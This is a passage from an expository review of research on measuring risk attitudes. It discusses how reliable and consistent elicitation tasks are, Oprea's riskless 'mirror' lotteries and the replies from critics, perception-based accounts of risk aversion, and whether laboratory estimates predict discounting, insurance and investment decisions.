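Crosetto and Filippin suspect that some of the variation is intentional, because people who face several gambles may play safe in one and take a chance in the next. They therefore gave each of the 444 people in their own comparison a single task. The estimates of r still differed greatly between tasks, so repetition can't explain the differences between group averages. But a design with one task per person can't show whether individuals are consistent across tasks.

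If people do each task twice, a researcher can correct for the noise in their answers. The correlation between the two versions of a task estimates its reliability. Dividing the observed correlation between two different tasks by the square root of the product of their reliabilities then estimates the true correlation. Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv (2019) developed a more efficient version, in which each answer serves as an instrument for its duplicate. They applied it to repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology and found that correlations between different measures of risk attitudes were considerably higher after the correction.

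Bagaïni and colleagues' averages suggest something similar. They estimate the reliability of behavioural measures at 0.25 and that of self-ratings at 0.61. Correcting for noise raises the average correlation between behavioural measures from 0.20 to 0.8 (0.20 divided by 0.25), but it raises a correlation of 0.1 between a self-rating and a behavioural measure to only about 0.26. The calculation is crude because the averages come from different sets of measures, but it suggests that behavioural tasks may agree with each other much better than the raw correlations imply, while noise explains little of the disagreement between tasks and self-ratings.

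Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that poor reliability is the main problem, because reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in correlations between measures. But that figure only shows how much reliability explains why some pairs of measures agree better than others. If nearly all behavioural tasks are unreliable, reliability will explain little of the difference between pairs of tasks, even though poor reliability lowers every correlation.

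Two studies provide better evidence that noise is not the whole explanation. Zhou and Hey's subjects answered between 48 and 81 questions per method, so random errors should largely have averaged out, yet some of the correlations were close to zero. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) compared six methods and, according to Holzmeister and Stefan, still found substantial differences after allowing for measurement error and numeracy.

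Duplicate questions don't average out errors that a person repeats whenever they do a particular task. In *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023) found no average relationship between cognitive ability and risk taking in behavioural tasks, but the relationship differed greatly between tasks. If weak arithmetic affects each task differently, it will lower the correlation between tasks however many questions a person answers.

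### Tasks with different ranges

Tasks can also disagree because they cover different ranges of r. Someone with r = −0.5 and someone with r = 0.1 both choose the riskiest gamble on the Eckel–Grossman menu, but in the bomb task the first collects 60 boxes and the second collects 47. Only the bomb task distinguishes them, which lowers the correlation between the tasks even if both people have perfectly stable preferences. Zhou and Hey cite a later version of Crosetto and Filippin's paper, in which simulations showed that the mechanics of the tasks produce part of the disagreement usually found between them.

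Holzmeister and Stefan therefore checked whether the ranges of r implied by each student's choices in the four tasks overlapped. Someone with a constant r who made no mistakes would have an overlap in all six pairs of tasks. The students averaged 2.8 overlaps, while simulated subjects who chose at random averaged 1.3. Most simulated subjects with a stable r and moderate noise had more overlaps than the real students.

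In another simulation, each simulated subject's four choices came from four different, randomly selected students. The results looked much like those of the real students, even though the real choices had significant positive correlations across tasks and so can't have been independent. Counting overlaps therefore seems to be a poor way to detect a weak relationship.

Csermely and Rabas gave all nine lists in their Vienna study the same range, and people still switched at different rows, so differences in range cannot explain the results.

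### One person, three values of r

If people don't obey EUT, converting their choices into r can make consistent people look inconsistent. Take someone with linear utility who weights probabilities according to Tversky and Kahneman's formula with γ = 0.61. On Holt and Laury's list, her choices imply an r between 0.15 and 0.41. From the Eckel–Grossman menu she takes the riskiest gamble, which implies an r below 0.20. In the bomb task she goes past 50 boxes, because she weights a 50% chance of winning at only 0.42 but a 34% chance at nearly 0.34. She stops at 66, which implies an r of about −0.9. An experimenter who assumes EUT would call her mildly risk averse in one task and strongly risk loving in another, even though her preferences never changed.

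The evidence suggests that the best-known alternatives to EUT do not reconcile the answers from different tasks. In Zhou and Hey's data, allowing for probability weighting did not bring the methods closer together. Csermely and Rabas reached the same conclusions about their lists when they assumed prospect theory or other utility functions. Pedroni and colleagues found no sign that each person consistently followed either EUT or prospect theory across tasks. A theory that nobody has tried on these data might still reconcile the answers.

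### The same people months later

The remaining possibility is that people have no stable risk attitude for the tasks to measure. If attitudes shift from month to month, the correlation between two measurements should fall as the time between them increases.

Steffen Andersen, Glenn Harrison and colleagues had a panel of Danish adults complete Holt and Laury's kind of list again within 17 months. Csermely and Rabas summarise the result by saying that risk attitudes varied somewhat but did not generally rise or fall. This is reassuring for estimates of a population's average, but it is weaker evidence about individuals, because the average can stay the same while individual attitudes shift in opposite directions.

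In Bagaïni and colleagues' data, correlations between repeated measurements show how well people keep their rank relative to others. For self-ratings, these correlations start fairly high and fall substantially as the interval between measurements grows. Self-ratings are somewhat less stable than the major personality traits, and are most stable in middle age. For behavioural tasks, the correlations are low even over short intervals and fall less after that. This pattern suggests noisy measurement more than changing attitudes, because real change would take time to build up. However, few panels have repeated behavioural tasks, especially over long periods.

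The common factor, R, is much more stable. Frey and colleagues tested 109 of their participants again after six months and found a retest reliability of 0.85. Some part of how people describe their own risk taking clearly lasts, but this doesn't mean the same trait governs their choices among lotteries.

Zhou and Hey conclude that subjects have no stable way of evaluating lotteries that carries over from one method to another, and that risk aversion may be meaningful only within a particular method. They advise experimenters to estimate it from the decision they want to explain. An economist studying auctions would then find the r that best fits the bids, instead of measuring it beforehand with a choice list. This avoids transferring r between tasks but gives up an independent check, because an r estimated from the bids will also reflect anything else that affects them.

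Low correlations between tasks could mean that people have one stable attitude that each task measures badly, or that they have a separate attitude for each task. To tell which, a researcher would have to repeat several tasks on different days. If there is one attitude, the correlations between tasks should approach 1 after correction for noise. If there are several, each person's results on the same task should be similar over time, while the corrected correlations between tasks remain low. The results from the California students point towards the first explanation and Zhou and Hey's towards the second, but Zhou and Hey did not retest anyone, so the differences they found between methods might have disappeared by the following week.

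## Whether lottery choices reveal preferences or difficulty with the problem

People may also answer differently from task to task because they find lotteries hard to evaluate and fall back on rough rules that depend on the layout. An estimated r or γ would then partly reflect these rules rather than attitudes to risk. Ryan Oprea tested this by removing the risk from lotteries while describing them in the same way.

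### Lotteries with the risk taken out

In Oprea (2024), *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, each lottery is a set of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes hold $25 and ten hold nothing. The experimenter opens one box at random and pays what is inside, so the subject has a 90% chance of $25. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the experimenter pays the average amount per box, which is $22.50, the lottery's expected value. Anyone who prefers more money to less should value the mirror at $22.50, whatever her attitude to risk.

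In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued twelve lotteries and their twelve mirrors. The software randomized which set each person saw first. Ten of the lotteries offered a gain or loss of $25 with a probability between 10% and 90%. For these, a choice list compared the boxes with a sure sum that changed in $1 steps, and subjects could switch only once. The other two measured loss aversion by finding the gain that would make up for an even chance of losing $10 or $15. Each person had a one in five chance of being paid for a randomly drawn row.

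With lotteries, people showed the usual fourfold pattern, which includes overvaluing small chances of winning. The pattern was 97% as strong with mirrors, which pay a lottery's expected value for certain. For example, the mirror of an even chance of winning $14 or losing $10 pays a sure $2. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, although rejecting a mirror like this one means giving up certain money.

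Subjects who departed further from expected value with mirrors, in the direction of these patterns, also tended to do so with lotteries (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14% of subjects showed the patterns with lotteries but not with mirrors. The results were similar when Oprea used four boxes instead of 100 to simplify the arithmetic. Switching from choice lists to the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) procedure changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. Among 113 students whose incentives were five times as large, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

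### Estimated preferences that may be mistakes

If Oprea is right, a structural model can describe lottery choices accurately and still misstate what people want. Someone with linear utility and γ = 0.61 values a 90% chance of $25 at $17.79. If she gives the mirror the same value, an experimenter who fits rank-dependent utility (RDU) to her answers will find the same γ, even though the mirror involves no probabilities.

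This distinction matters when economists use estimated preferences to judge people's decisions, as Gao and colleagues did with insurance. Suppose an insurer offers to replace a woman's 90% chance of $25 with a sure $18. According to her estimated preferences, she gains 21 cents by accepting. But if her low valuation of the gamble was a mistake and she is really risk neutral, she loses $4.50.

Oprea claims only that lottery valuations are an unreliable guide to people's attitudes to risk, not that people have none. His evidence bears more directly on probability weighting and loss aversion than on the curvature of utility. But researchers usually estimate these parameters together, so a mistake that looks like probability weighting can also distort the estimate of r.

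### Confusion, carelessness and the choice of average

Oprea's instructions included four multiple-choice questions about a lottery and four about its mirror. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed his data and found that 75% of subjects had answered at least one question wrongly. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Banki and colleagues concluded that a confusing design had made valuations of lotteries and mirrors look alike.

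Uri Simonsohn, writing on the blog Data Colada, compared Oprea's results with those of earlier experiments. About 21% of Oprea's subjects valued a clearly worse prospect above a better one, for instance a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in the earlier experiments. Among Oprea's subjects who had answered every question correctly, the figure was still 12.4%.

Careless answers alone can produce the fourfold pattern. On a list from $0 to $25, someone who switches at a random row will switch at $12.50 on average, which is too high for a 10% chance of $25 and too low for a 90% chance. Suppose 70% of people value mirrors correctly and 30% switch at random:

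| Mirror | Correct value | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of $25 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $5.50 |
| 90% of $25 | $22.50 | $22.50 | $19.50 |

Banki and colleagues had relied on medians, which show no distortion, but the means show a large one. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, showed that the mean valuations of mirrors still follow the fourfold pattern among people who made no errors on the questions. About three quarters of departures from expected value were in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries was just as strong in this group.

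However, the careless minority in the example would produce similar results. About nine in ten of their answers for the 10% mirror would be too high, and people who are careless with mirrors are probably careless with lotteries too. The means show that errors tend to go in one direction, but not that most people make them.

Oprea and his critics also disagree about why some subjects answered the questions incorrectly. Subjects had to correct each answer before continuing, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first question to the last. Only 10% of subjects consistently answered as if the mirror were a lottery. Oprea therefore thinks the wrong answers mostly reflect low effort. He points out that people with more wrong answers also showed a stronger pattern with lotteries, which mistaking mirrors for lotteries can't explain.

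In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, Oprea accepts that people may drift towards the middle of the range, and says he designed mirrors to measure this behaviour. If people treat lotteries the same way, ordinary lottery valuations contain the same error. Simonsohn replies that the experiment was unusually confusing, so its error rate can't be applied to earlier studies. The high rate of incoherent answers supports Simonsohn's view of the size of the problem, but it doesn't show that earlier lists were free of it.

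In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that the patterns can arise without risk but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general principles of perception and expected some of the choices it describes to be irrational. In Wakker's view, complexity helps to explain probability weighting but does not replace it. Oprea agrees that prospect theory can describe mental shortcuts. His results are therefore a greater challenge to economists who treat γ and λ as tastes that policy should respect than to those who use them to describe behaviour.

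Choices between two options avoid the pull towards the middle of a list, but the evidence from them conflicts. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made almost the same choices with lotteries as with mirrors. George Wu, who co-wrote the comment, found large differences. Data Colada reports that people in Wu's experiment took more risk for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, but not with mirrors.

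### Risk aversion from imprecise perception

A person who understands a lottery and tries to maximise her average earnings can still look risk averse if she perceives the amounts imprecisely. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford published a model of this in 2021, following a working paper called *Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias*.

In their model, a subject with linear utility chooses between a sure sum C and a probability p of a larger prize X. She knows p exactly, but her impressions of C and X are noisy. Her choice follows from four steps:

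1. Her impression of each amount is a random draw from a normal distribution centred on its logarithm, with standard deviation ν. Using logarithms makes her errors proportional to the amount.
2. From experience, she expects the logarithms of such amounts to vary around a typical value with standard deviation σ. An unusually large impression is probably partly error, so she moves her estimate towards the typical value. The weight she keeps on her impression is β = σ² / (σ² + ν²).
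3. She adjusts both amounts in this way, which makes them seem closer together than they are. Without any random error in her impressions, she would estimate the ratio of X to C as (X/C)^β instead of X/C.
4. She takes the lottery if p times her estimate of X is greater than her estimate of C. She will do so half the time when p × (X/C)^β = 1, or C = X × p^(1/β).

If ν is half of σ, β is 0.8, and she treats an even chance of $40 as equal to a sure $16.82, although its expected value is $20. Under expected utility theory (EUT), the certainty equivalent would be X × p^(1/(1−r)), so an experimenter who assumes EUT will estimate r as 1 − β, or 0.2, although the subject's utility is linear.

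A decision maker with imprecise impressions of the amounts does best by adjusting her estimates, because this makes them more accurate on average. A planner who saw the amounts clearly could still choose better for her. In the model, less precise perception makes her choices more random and also makes her appear more risk averse, whereas structural models usually treat randomness and risk aversion as separate.

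This version of the model can't explain every pattern. It implies the same relative risk aversion at all stakes, but Holt and Laury's subjects became more cautious as the prizes grew. It also implies that someone with β = 0.8 values a 10% chance of $25 at $1.41, while people usually value such chances at more than the expected value of $2.50. The model could explain this only if her perception of probabilities were imprecise too.

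Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) studied the related idea that people who are unsure how to value a lottery move their answers towards a default. Suppose the default is even odds, and a subject with linear utility gives it a quarter of the weight and the stated probability the rest. She treats a 10% chance as 20% and a 90% chance as 80%, so she values a 10% chance of $25 at $5 and a 90% chance at $20. Her doubt about the right answer produces valuations that look like probability weighting.

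Enke and Graeber measured this doubt, which they call cognitive uncertainty, by asking people how certain they were of their own valuations. Those who were less certain showed stronger probability weighting, and so did people who faced more complicated versions of the lotteries. Oprea also found that people with more doubt showed stronger patterns, both with lotteries and with mirrors. People who decided quickly or gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions also showed stronger patterns.

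### Three tests of whether a choice could be improved

A person may report low confidence because she thinks she has chosen badly, or only because she is unsure whether her gamble will pay off. *When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares confidence with two other ways of identifying improvable choices. An improvable choice is defined there as one that a planner would make differently if he had the same information, fully knew the person's aims and could optimise perfectly.

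In their main experiment, 999 people made 20 choices each. The lotteries were bags of coloured tickets, and a typical choice was between a sure sum and a chance of $30. The sure sum was $1 above the lottery's expected value in half the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so a risk-neutral person would take it 50% of the time. In other tasks, both chances of winning, including the certain one, were a fifth as large, to test for the common ratio effect. In the riskless tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, written as a formula such as 0.8 × $30.

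Bernheim and colleagues applied three tests:

- **Understanding.** Subjects filled in a table with the chance and the prize for each colour of ticket. A wrong entry suggests that the choice is unreliable.
- **Confidence.** Subjects rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. A rating below 50 suggests that the choice is improvable.
- **Pattern matching.** If people show the same pattern in riskless tasks, where it must be a mistake, it may be a mistake with lotteries too. This is the logic of Oprea's mirrors.

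| Test | Groups compared | Took the sure sum | Common ratio effect, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Correct table / table with errors | 75% / 67% | 15 / 8 |
| Confidence | 50 or above / below 50 | 78% / 43% | 19 / −15 |
| Pattern matching | Lotteries / riskless tasks | 76% / 64% | 17 / 14 |

The tests give conflicting results. People who understood the lotteries were more risk averse than those who did not, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to cause risk aversion. Judging by confidence, people err by taking too much risk, but pattern matching suggests that risk aversion is the mistake, because people favoured the option that needed no calculation even when there was no risk.

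The table of chances and prizes is a limited test. In the riskless tasks, where one option is always better, it missed about a quarter of the wrong choices. Some people filled it in correctly but still chose the smaller sum, perhaps because they did not trust their own arithmetic.

To find out what low confidence means, Bernheim and colleagues asked another 600 people to rate eight possible reasons for it. For half of the lottery choices, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Doubts about the decision itself, such as having misunderstood the options or used a poor shortcut, were among the top-rated reasons for only 22% of lottery choices, compared with 52% in the riskless tasks. A more precise question about whether people had made their best decision raised the figure for lotteries to 38%. Low confidence may still predict probability weighting, as Enke and Graeber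 found, but it is weak evidence that people think they have made a mistake.

How closely the patterns matched depended on how clearly the experimenters explained that there was no risk. The table shows how often people chose the sure sum over the lottery, or over the riskless option that required a calculation. The last two rows come from a version in which the experimenters paid the average of all the tickets, as in Oprea's design.

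| Version | Lotteries | Riskless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, tables filled in after all choices | 76% | 64% |
| Main experiment, tables filled in before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Similar tasks, with a reminder that there is no risk | 77% | 56% |
| Average of all tickets | 78% | 60% |
| Average of all tickets, with a reminder | 76% | 53% |

Risk aversion with lotteries hardly changed, but apparent risk aversion in riskless tasks nearly disappeared. When people filled in the tables before choosing, they described 12% of the riskless tasks as if the payment were uncertain. They chose the "safe" option in 71% of those tasks, compared with 53% of the other riskless tasks. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the matching pattern arose mostly because people mistook riskless tasks for lotteries.

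They also question Oprea's explanation that wrong answers to comprehension questions reflect low effort. In their version of his design, people who answered every question correctly chose the sure sum over a lottery 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. Oprea had found somewhat stronger patterns among people with wrong answers. Carelessness could explain both results. It moves valuations towards the middle of a list, which exaggerates the fourfold pattern, but moves choices towards 50%, which hides risk aversion. However, it can't explain why people with wrong answers chose the "safe" option in 58% of the riskless tasks, where random choice would give 50%.

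This evidence weakens the case that risk aversion in simple choices is a mistake, but a bias could affect lotteries without affecting their riskless mirrors. In the version based on Oprea's design, 70% of people said they had calculated in the mirror tasks, but only 50% said so for lotteries. Arithmetic may correct a bias in the mirror tasks that remains when people judge lotteries by intuition. Bernheim and colleagues also studied choices rather than valuations, so they did not directly test the fourfold pattern that Oprea found.

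### What a structural modeller can reply

Even if an estimated γ comes from a shortcut, an economist who only wants to predict choices can still use it, provided people use the same shortcut in the new setting. Wakker adds that economists can remove a bias once they have estimated it. In 2001, he and two colleagues showed how to correct choices for probability weighting and loss aversion to recover utilities better suited to judging policy.

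A model can also include the shortcut. Belzil and Jagelka did this for inattention, and a researcher could do the same for the pull towards the middle of a list:

stated value = k × true value + (1 − k) × middle of the list.

The true value of a mirror is known, so we can calculate k from people's answers to mirrors. With the mean answers of $5.50 and $19.50 in the earlier example, k is 0.7. If the same people gave a mean of $5.50 for the lottery with a 10% chance of $25, the model would imply that the lottery's true value is $2.50 and that there is no probability weighting. But this assumes k is the same for lotteries and mirrors, which is doubtful if people calculate more often with mirrors.

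Imprecise perception is harder to separate from curved utility. When people choose between a sure sum and a chance of a single prize, β = 0.8 and r = 0.2 imply the same certainty equivalents, so more choices of this kind won't distinguish them. Oprea suggests making lotteries easier to evaluate without removing the risk, but it is hard to check whether this has worked. Showing people the expected value, for instance, seems to have little effect on how they evaluate lotteries, perhaps because they still have to work out how much risk they want.

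A better test would change how precisely people perceive the amounts and see whether their average risk aversion changes. The same subjects could make some choices with plenty of time and others under a short time limit, after the experimenter had checked that they understood the chances and prizes. Suppose the time limit doubles ν from σ/2 to σ, so that β falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The table shows the sure sum that people would choose half the time over a 50% chance of $40.

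| Explanation | Plenty of time | Short time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear utility, imprecise perception | $16.82 | $10.00 |
| r = 0.2, with Fechner errors | $16.82 | $16.82 |

If risk aversion comes from curved utility, the time limit should make choices more random without changing this sum. But people in a hurry may take the sure amount because it is easier to understand, so the experimenter should also vary the range of prizes that subjects see during the session, with no time limit. A wider range raises σ, which gives people more reason to trust an unusually large or small impression. Imprecise perception then predicts less risk aversion for the same $40 lottery, while a fixed utility curve predicts no change.

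## Carrying the measures beyond the laboratory lottery

Economists mostly estimate risk attitudes to use them elsewhere, such as to correct another measurement or explain what people do with their own money. They then have to assume that r still applies when the prize arrives next year, has an uncertain value or is thousands of times larger.

### Impatience and curved utility

A discount rate measures how much less people value a benefit for each year they have to wait. Suppose a subject is indifferent between $100 today and $121 in a year. If her utility is linear, her discount rate is 21%. If her r is 0.5, the two sums have utilities of 20 and 22, so the later sum gives her only 10% more utility and her discount rate is 10%. She demands a large sum partly because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and an experimenter who assumes linear utility mistakes this for impatience.

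Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, had 253 Danish adults choose between lotteries and between sums of money at different dates. They estimated r and the discount rate jointly. When they assumed linear utility, the discount rate was 25.2% a year. When they allowed for curvature, it fell to 10.1%, much closer to the interest rates people face.

They estimated r at about 0.74 and assumed that people add each payment to an ordinary day's spending of 118 kroner. For someone with that r, receiving 3,756 kroner instead of 3,000 means 25.2% more money but only about 10% more added utility. The assumption about spending matters a good deal. With the same r, the discount rate would be 6% if people added the payment to nothing, and about 20% if they added it to a month's spending. (Changing the assumption would also change the estimate of r, so these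 figures only show how sensitive the calculation is.)

The correction also requires the same utility curve to govern choices between lotteries and choices between payments at different dates. Being averse to risk may not be the same as wanting to spread income evenly over time. *Is there one unifying concept of utility?* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments in which utility was more curved under risk than over time, and the two curvatures were uncorrelated across people.

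Cheung (2019), in *Eliciting utility curvature in time preference*, compared them using the same kind of choice list for both. In one list, the balanced option paid $17 in a week and $20 some weeks later, and the unbalanced option paid $1 in a week and $38 on the later date. The delay between payments shrank from 27 weeks to zero down the list. A patient person with linear utility would give up $16 of the first payment to gain $18 in the second. With r = 0.5, losing the $16 would lower her utility by nearly twice as much as the extra $18 would raise it, so she would choose the balanced option in every row where the dates differ, even if she were perfectly patient. In other lists, the later-paying option was the more balanced one, which allowed Cheung to separate curvature from impatience.

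People slightly preferred balanced payments. The estimated r over time was about a tenth of the r from lotteries. In the example of $100 or $121, an r of 0.05 would reduce the discount rate only from 21% to about 20%. Cheung also found no correlation between the two kinds of curvature, and models that forced them to be equal predicted the choices over time poorly.

In *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, Andreoni and Sprenger let subjects divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. When both payments were certain, most subjects put everything on one date, which suggests nearly linear utility. In *Measuring Time Preferences*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger found that such budgets predicted new choices better than a pair of choice lists, one for risk and one for time, although both methods fitted the original choices equally well. Other researchers found convex utility in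 the same data with a different statistical method, so the estimates from budgets are not settled.

In another experiment, people split their budgets more evenly when both payments were uncertain, which seemed to show that they have separate utility functions for certain and risky payments. But Cheung (2013), in *On the Elicitation of Time Preference under Conditions of Risk*, found that the difference disappeared with a choice list.

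In *Discounting Behavior*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2014) argue that a correction for curvature is necessary because discount rates apply to utility, not money. Near-linear choices over dated payments don't refute this. Someone who receives $38 in a month can borrow against it or save it, so she may not care when the money arrives even if she wants to spread her spending evenly. The same researchers have nevertheless moved away from the simplest version of their model. They later found that people prefer lotteries in which high income at one date offsets low income at the other to lotteries that make income high at both dates or low at both, which adding up a single utility function across dates cannot explain.

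The evidence supports the direction of the Danish correction more strongly than its size. The estimated discount rate falls from 25.2% to 10.1% only if utility is as curved in choices over time as it is in lottery choices, and direct evidence on choices over time supports a much smaller adjustment.

### Coins of uncertain quality

Outside the laboratory, people often don't know exactly what a prize is worth. In *Naturally Occurring Preferences and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments*, Harrison, List and Towe (2007) studied this with coin collectors. Some chose between lotteries for money, some between lotteries for professionally graded coins, and some between lotteries for ungraded coins. A coin's value depends heavily on its condition, so a collector who won an ungraded coin was still somewhat unsure of its value.

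The collectors were moderately risk averse over money and about equally so over graded coins, but much more risk averse over ungraded coins. Harrison, List and Towe attribute the difference to background risk, a risk that remains whatever the person chooses.

Background risk can raise measured risk aversion even when preferences stay the same. A collector with r = 0.5 who knows what each coin is worth is indifferent between a toss for a $36 coin or a $4 coin and a sure $16 coin. If each coin is instead equally likely to be worth $4 more or $4 less than it seems, the toss could win her a coin worth $40, $32, $8 or $0, and she is indifferent between the toss and a sure coin that seems to be worth $14. An experimenter who ignored the uncertainty would estimate her r at 0.74.

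The result depends on the kind of uncertainty. If every coin could instead be worth 50% more or 50% less than it seems, both sides of the comparison would change by the same factor, and she would still be indifferent at $16. Expected utility theory (EUT) with constant relative risk aversion can therefore explain the extra caution only if the uncertainty is larger, relative to a coin's value, for cheap coins than for expensive ones. The collectors may also have had a separate motive, a dislike of not knowing the odds of each grade. Even so, the experiment shows that money prizes can substitute well for real goods in one setting and poorly in another that differs only in what people know about the goods.

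### Predicting insurance, investment and health

*Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk* (Charness, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) tested whether five common measures were related to decisions in everyday life. Each of the 1,122 participants, all members of a representative Dutch household panel, completed one measure: Holt and Laury's list, a six-gamble menu, the investment task, two of the lists from the Vietnamese villages, or survey questions about willingness to take risks.

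Participants also made three decisions framed as financial choices, about a portfolio, an insurance policy and a mortgage. Each participant was paid for one part of the experiment. Most of the measures were related to the portfolio and mortgage decisions, and the simpler ones did better than the Vietnamese lists. Only Holt and Laury's list was related to the insurance decision.

Charness and colleagues ran 36 regressions, one for each combination of a measure and a real behaviour, and found no relationship significant even at the 10% level. They then pooled the estimates of r from the four lottery measures. The table shows how each behaviour changed with a one-unit increase in risk aversion, such as from r = 0 to r = 1, controlling for age, sex and income.

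| Behaviour | Panel average | Change per unit of r | In the expected direction? | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | €28,500 | +€2,600 | yes | 0.35 |
| Share in risky investments | 7.0% | +0.4 points | no | 0.52 |
| Owns investment property | 5.2% | +0.6 points | no | 0.10 |
| Has financial insurance | 15.3% | +1.7 points | yes | 0.08 |
| Chose a higher health deductible | 22.8% | −1.0 points | yes | 0.41 |
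| Self-employed | 4.2% | +0.1 points | no | 0.85 |

These effects are tiny. A difference of one standard deviation in r goes with a difference of about 4% of a standard deviation in savings and about 3% in risky investments.

The pooled measure was imprecise, however. The average r differed greatly between the four tasks, partly because 43% of the people who saw the six-gamble menu chose the sure amount. The averages and spreads that Charness and colleagues report imply that about a third of the variance in the pooled r comes from which task a person completed. That part can't predict a person's savings, and the regressions did not remove it. Measurement noise weakens the relationship further. If a task's reliability is 0.25, the average that Bagaïni and colleagues estimated for behavioural measures, a true correlation of 0.2 with some real behaviour will appear as 0.1.

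The absence of an effect is also less certain for some behaviours than Charness and colleagues suggest. They call their result on self-employment firm because they calculate statistical power above 80% with 397 people. The same table lists 142,857 as the number of people needed to reach 80%, so one of these figures must be wrong. The standard error is more informative, and it implies that the odds of self-employment could be anywhere from 20% lower to 30% higher for each unit of r.

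Most studies of entrepreneurs have found that they describe themselves as more willing to take risks than other people but do not choose differently between lotteries. *Risk and Time Preferences of Entrepreneurs* (Andersen, Di Girolamo and colleagues, 2014) found no difference in risk aversion between Danish small-business owners and the general population under EUT, which measures risk aversion with a single parameter, r. When the model also allowed for probability weighting, the owners gave more weight to the best prize than the general population did.

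The evidence on health is just as mixed. Some researchers using Holt and Laury's list have found that more risk-averse people smoke and drink less and are more likely to wear seat belts. Among children and adolescents, however, Sutter and colleagues (2013) found that risk aversion was related to body mass index but not to smoking, drinking or saving. Galizzi and colleagues (2016) found no relationship between any of their measures and smoking or regular saving in a representative British sample.

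Answers to survey questions correlate somewhat better with behaviour outside the laboratory. Dohmen and colleagues found that answers to the German question about general willingness to take risks were correlated with owning stocks, playing sports, self-employment and smoking. In Frey and colleagues' data, the average correlation with reported risky activities was 0.13 for self-ratings and 0.03 for behavioural tasks. Even a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation, and some of it may arise from people describing themselves as risk takers because they smoke or gamble.

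Charness and colleagues found no relationship for the survey questions either, but their test was weak. Only 250 people answered these questions, so even a true correlation of 0.13 would be statistically significant only about half the time. They also recorded only whether each answer was above 5 in their analysis.

The highest correlation between any two of these behaviours was 0.17, so no single trait could predict all of them well. People also have to judge the odds for themselves when they buy insurance or start a business, and they may decide with a spouse or follow an adviser. A cautious person who thinks her house is safe from flooding may buy less insurance than a bold neighbour who expects a flood. To isolate the effect of risk attitudes, a researcher would at least have to ask what people believe about the risks they face.

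### From a few dollars to a fortune

Utility curvature estimated from small prizes can also imply absurd behaviour at large stakes. Matthew Rabin proved a general version of this result in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000). In one of his examples, a person would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If she maximizes the expected utility of her total wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

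To see why, let a be the average utility per dollar of the last $100 she owns.

1. She refuses the bet, so the next $110 adds less utility than the last $100. Each of those dollars is therefore worth at most 10/11 of a on average.
2. She would also refuse the bet if she were $110 richer, so each dollar in the following $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much again. The same applies to every further $110.
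3. The utility of all possible gains is therefore at most 110a × (10/11 + (10/11)² + …), which adds up to 1,100a.
4. In the other direction, utility per dollar rises by at least a tenth for every $110 she loses. A loss of $1,000 costs her at least 1,517a, which is more than any gain can make up for.

The small risk premiums seen in laboratories cause the same problem. Suppose a woman with $50,000 is indifferent between $16 and the coin toss for $36 or $4. If the utility formula applies to her total wealth, her r must be about 1,600 instead of 0.5. She would then refuse an even chance of losing $22 or gaining any sum, however large. Rabin concluded that something other than the curvature of utility over wealth must explain caution at small stakes, and suggested loss aversion.

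Cox and Sadiraj (2006), in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, replied that the argument applies only to one version of EUT. The theory allows utility to depend on total wealth, on the income from the gamble, or on both separately. If only income matters, refusing the same bet at every level of wealth gives information about only the same small part of the utility curve. Step 2 then fails, because the refusals imply nothing about the utility of a second $110 on top of the first.

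Most estimates of r in this literature already apply the formula to the prize alone, and Binswanger's comparison of prizes with wealth supports doing so. A person with r = 0.5 would value a coin toss for $36 million or $4 million at $16 million, which is cautious but not absurd.

Rabin's premise may also be false. Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, varied how much money students had in the experiment before they chose, and found that the students' aversion to small gambles did not persist across those levels. The theorem requires people to keep refusing small gambles over a sufficiently wide range of wealth, but the experiment tested only the range that a laboratory can provide.

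The reply rescues EUT, but leaves a practical problem. Someone with r = 0.5 faces a 1% chance of losing a $200,000 house, an average loss of $2,000. The most she would pay for full insurance depends on what we include in the formula:

| What enters the utility function | Most she would pay |
|---|---|
| The house alone | $3,980 |
| The house and $50,000 of other wealth | $2,756 |
| The house and $800,000 of other wealth | $2,110 |

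The economist can't tell which row to use from a laboratory estimate of r. She also can't treat the loss as a negative prize, because the formula gives no utility for negative prizes when r is 0.5.

### Who comes to the experiment

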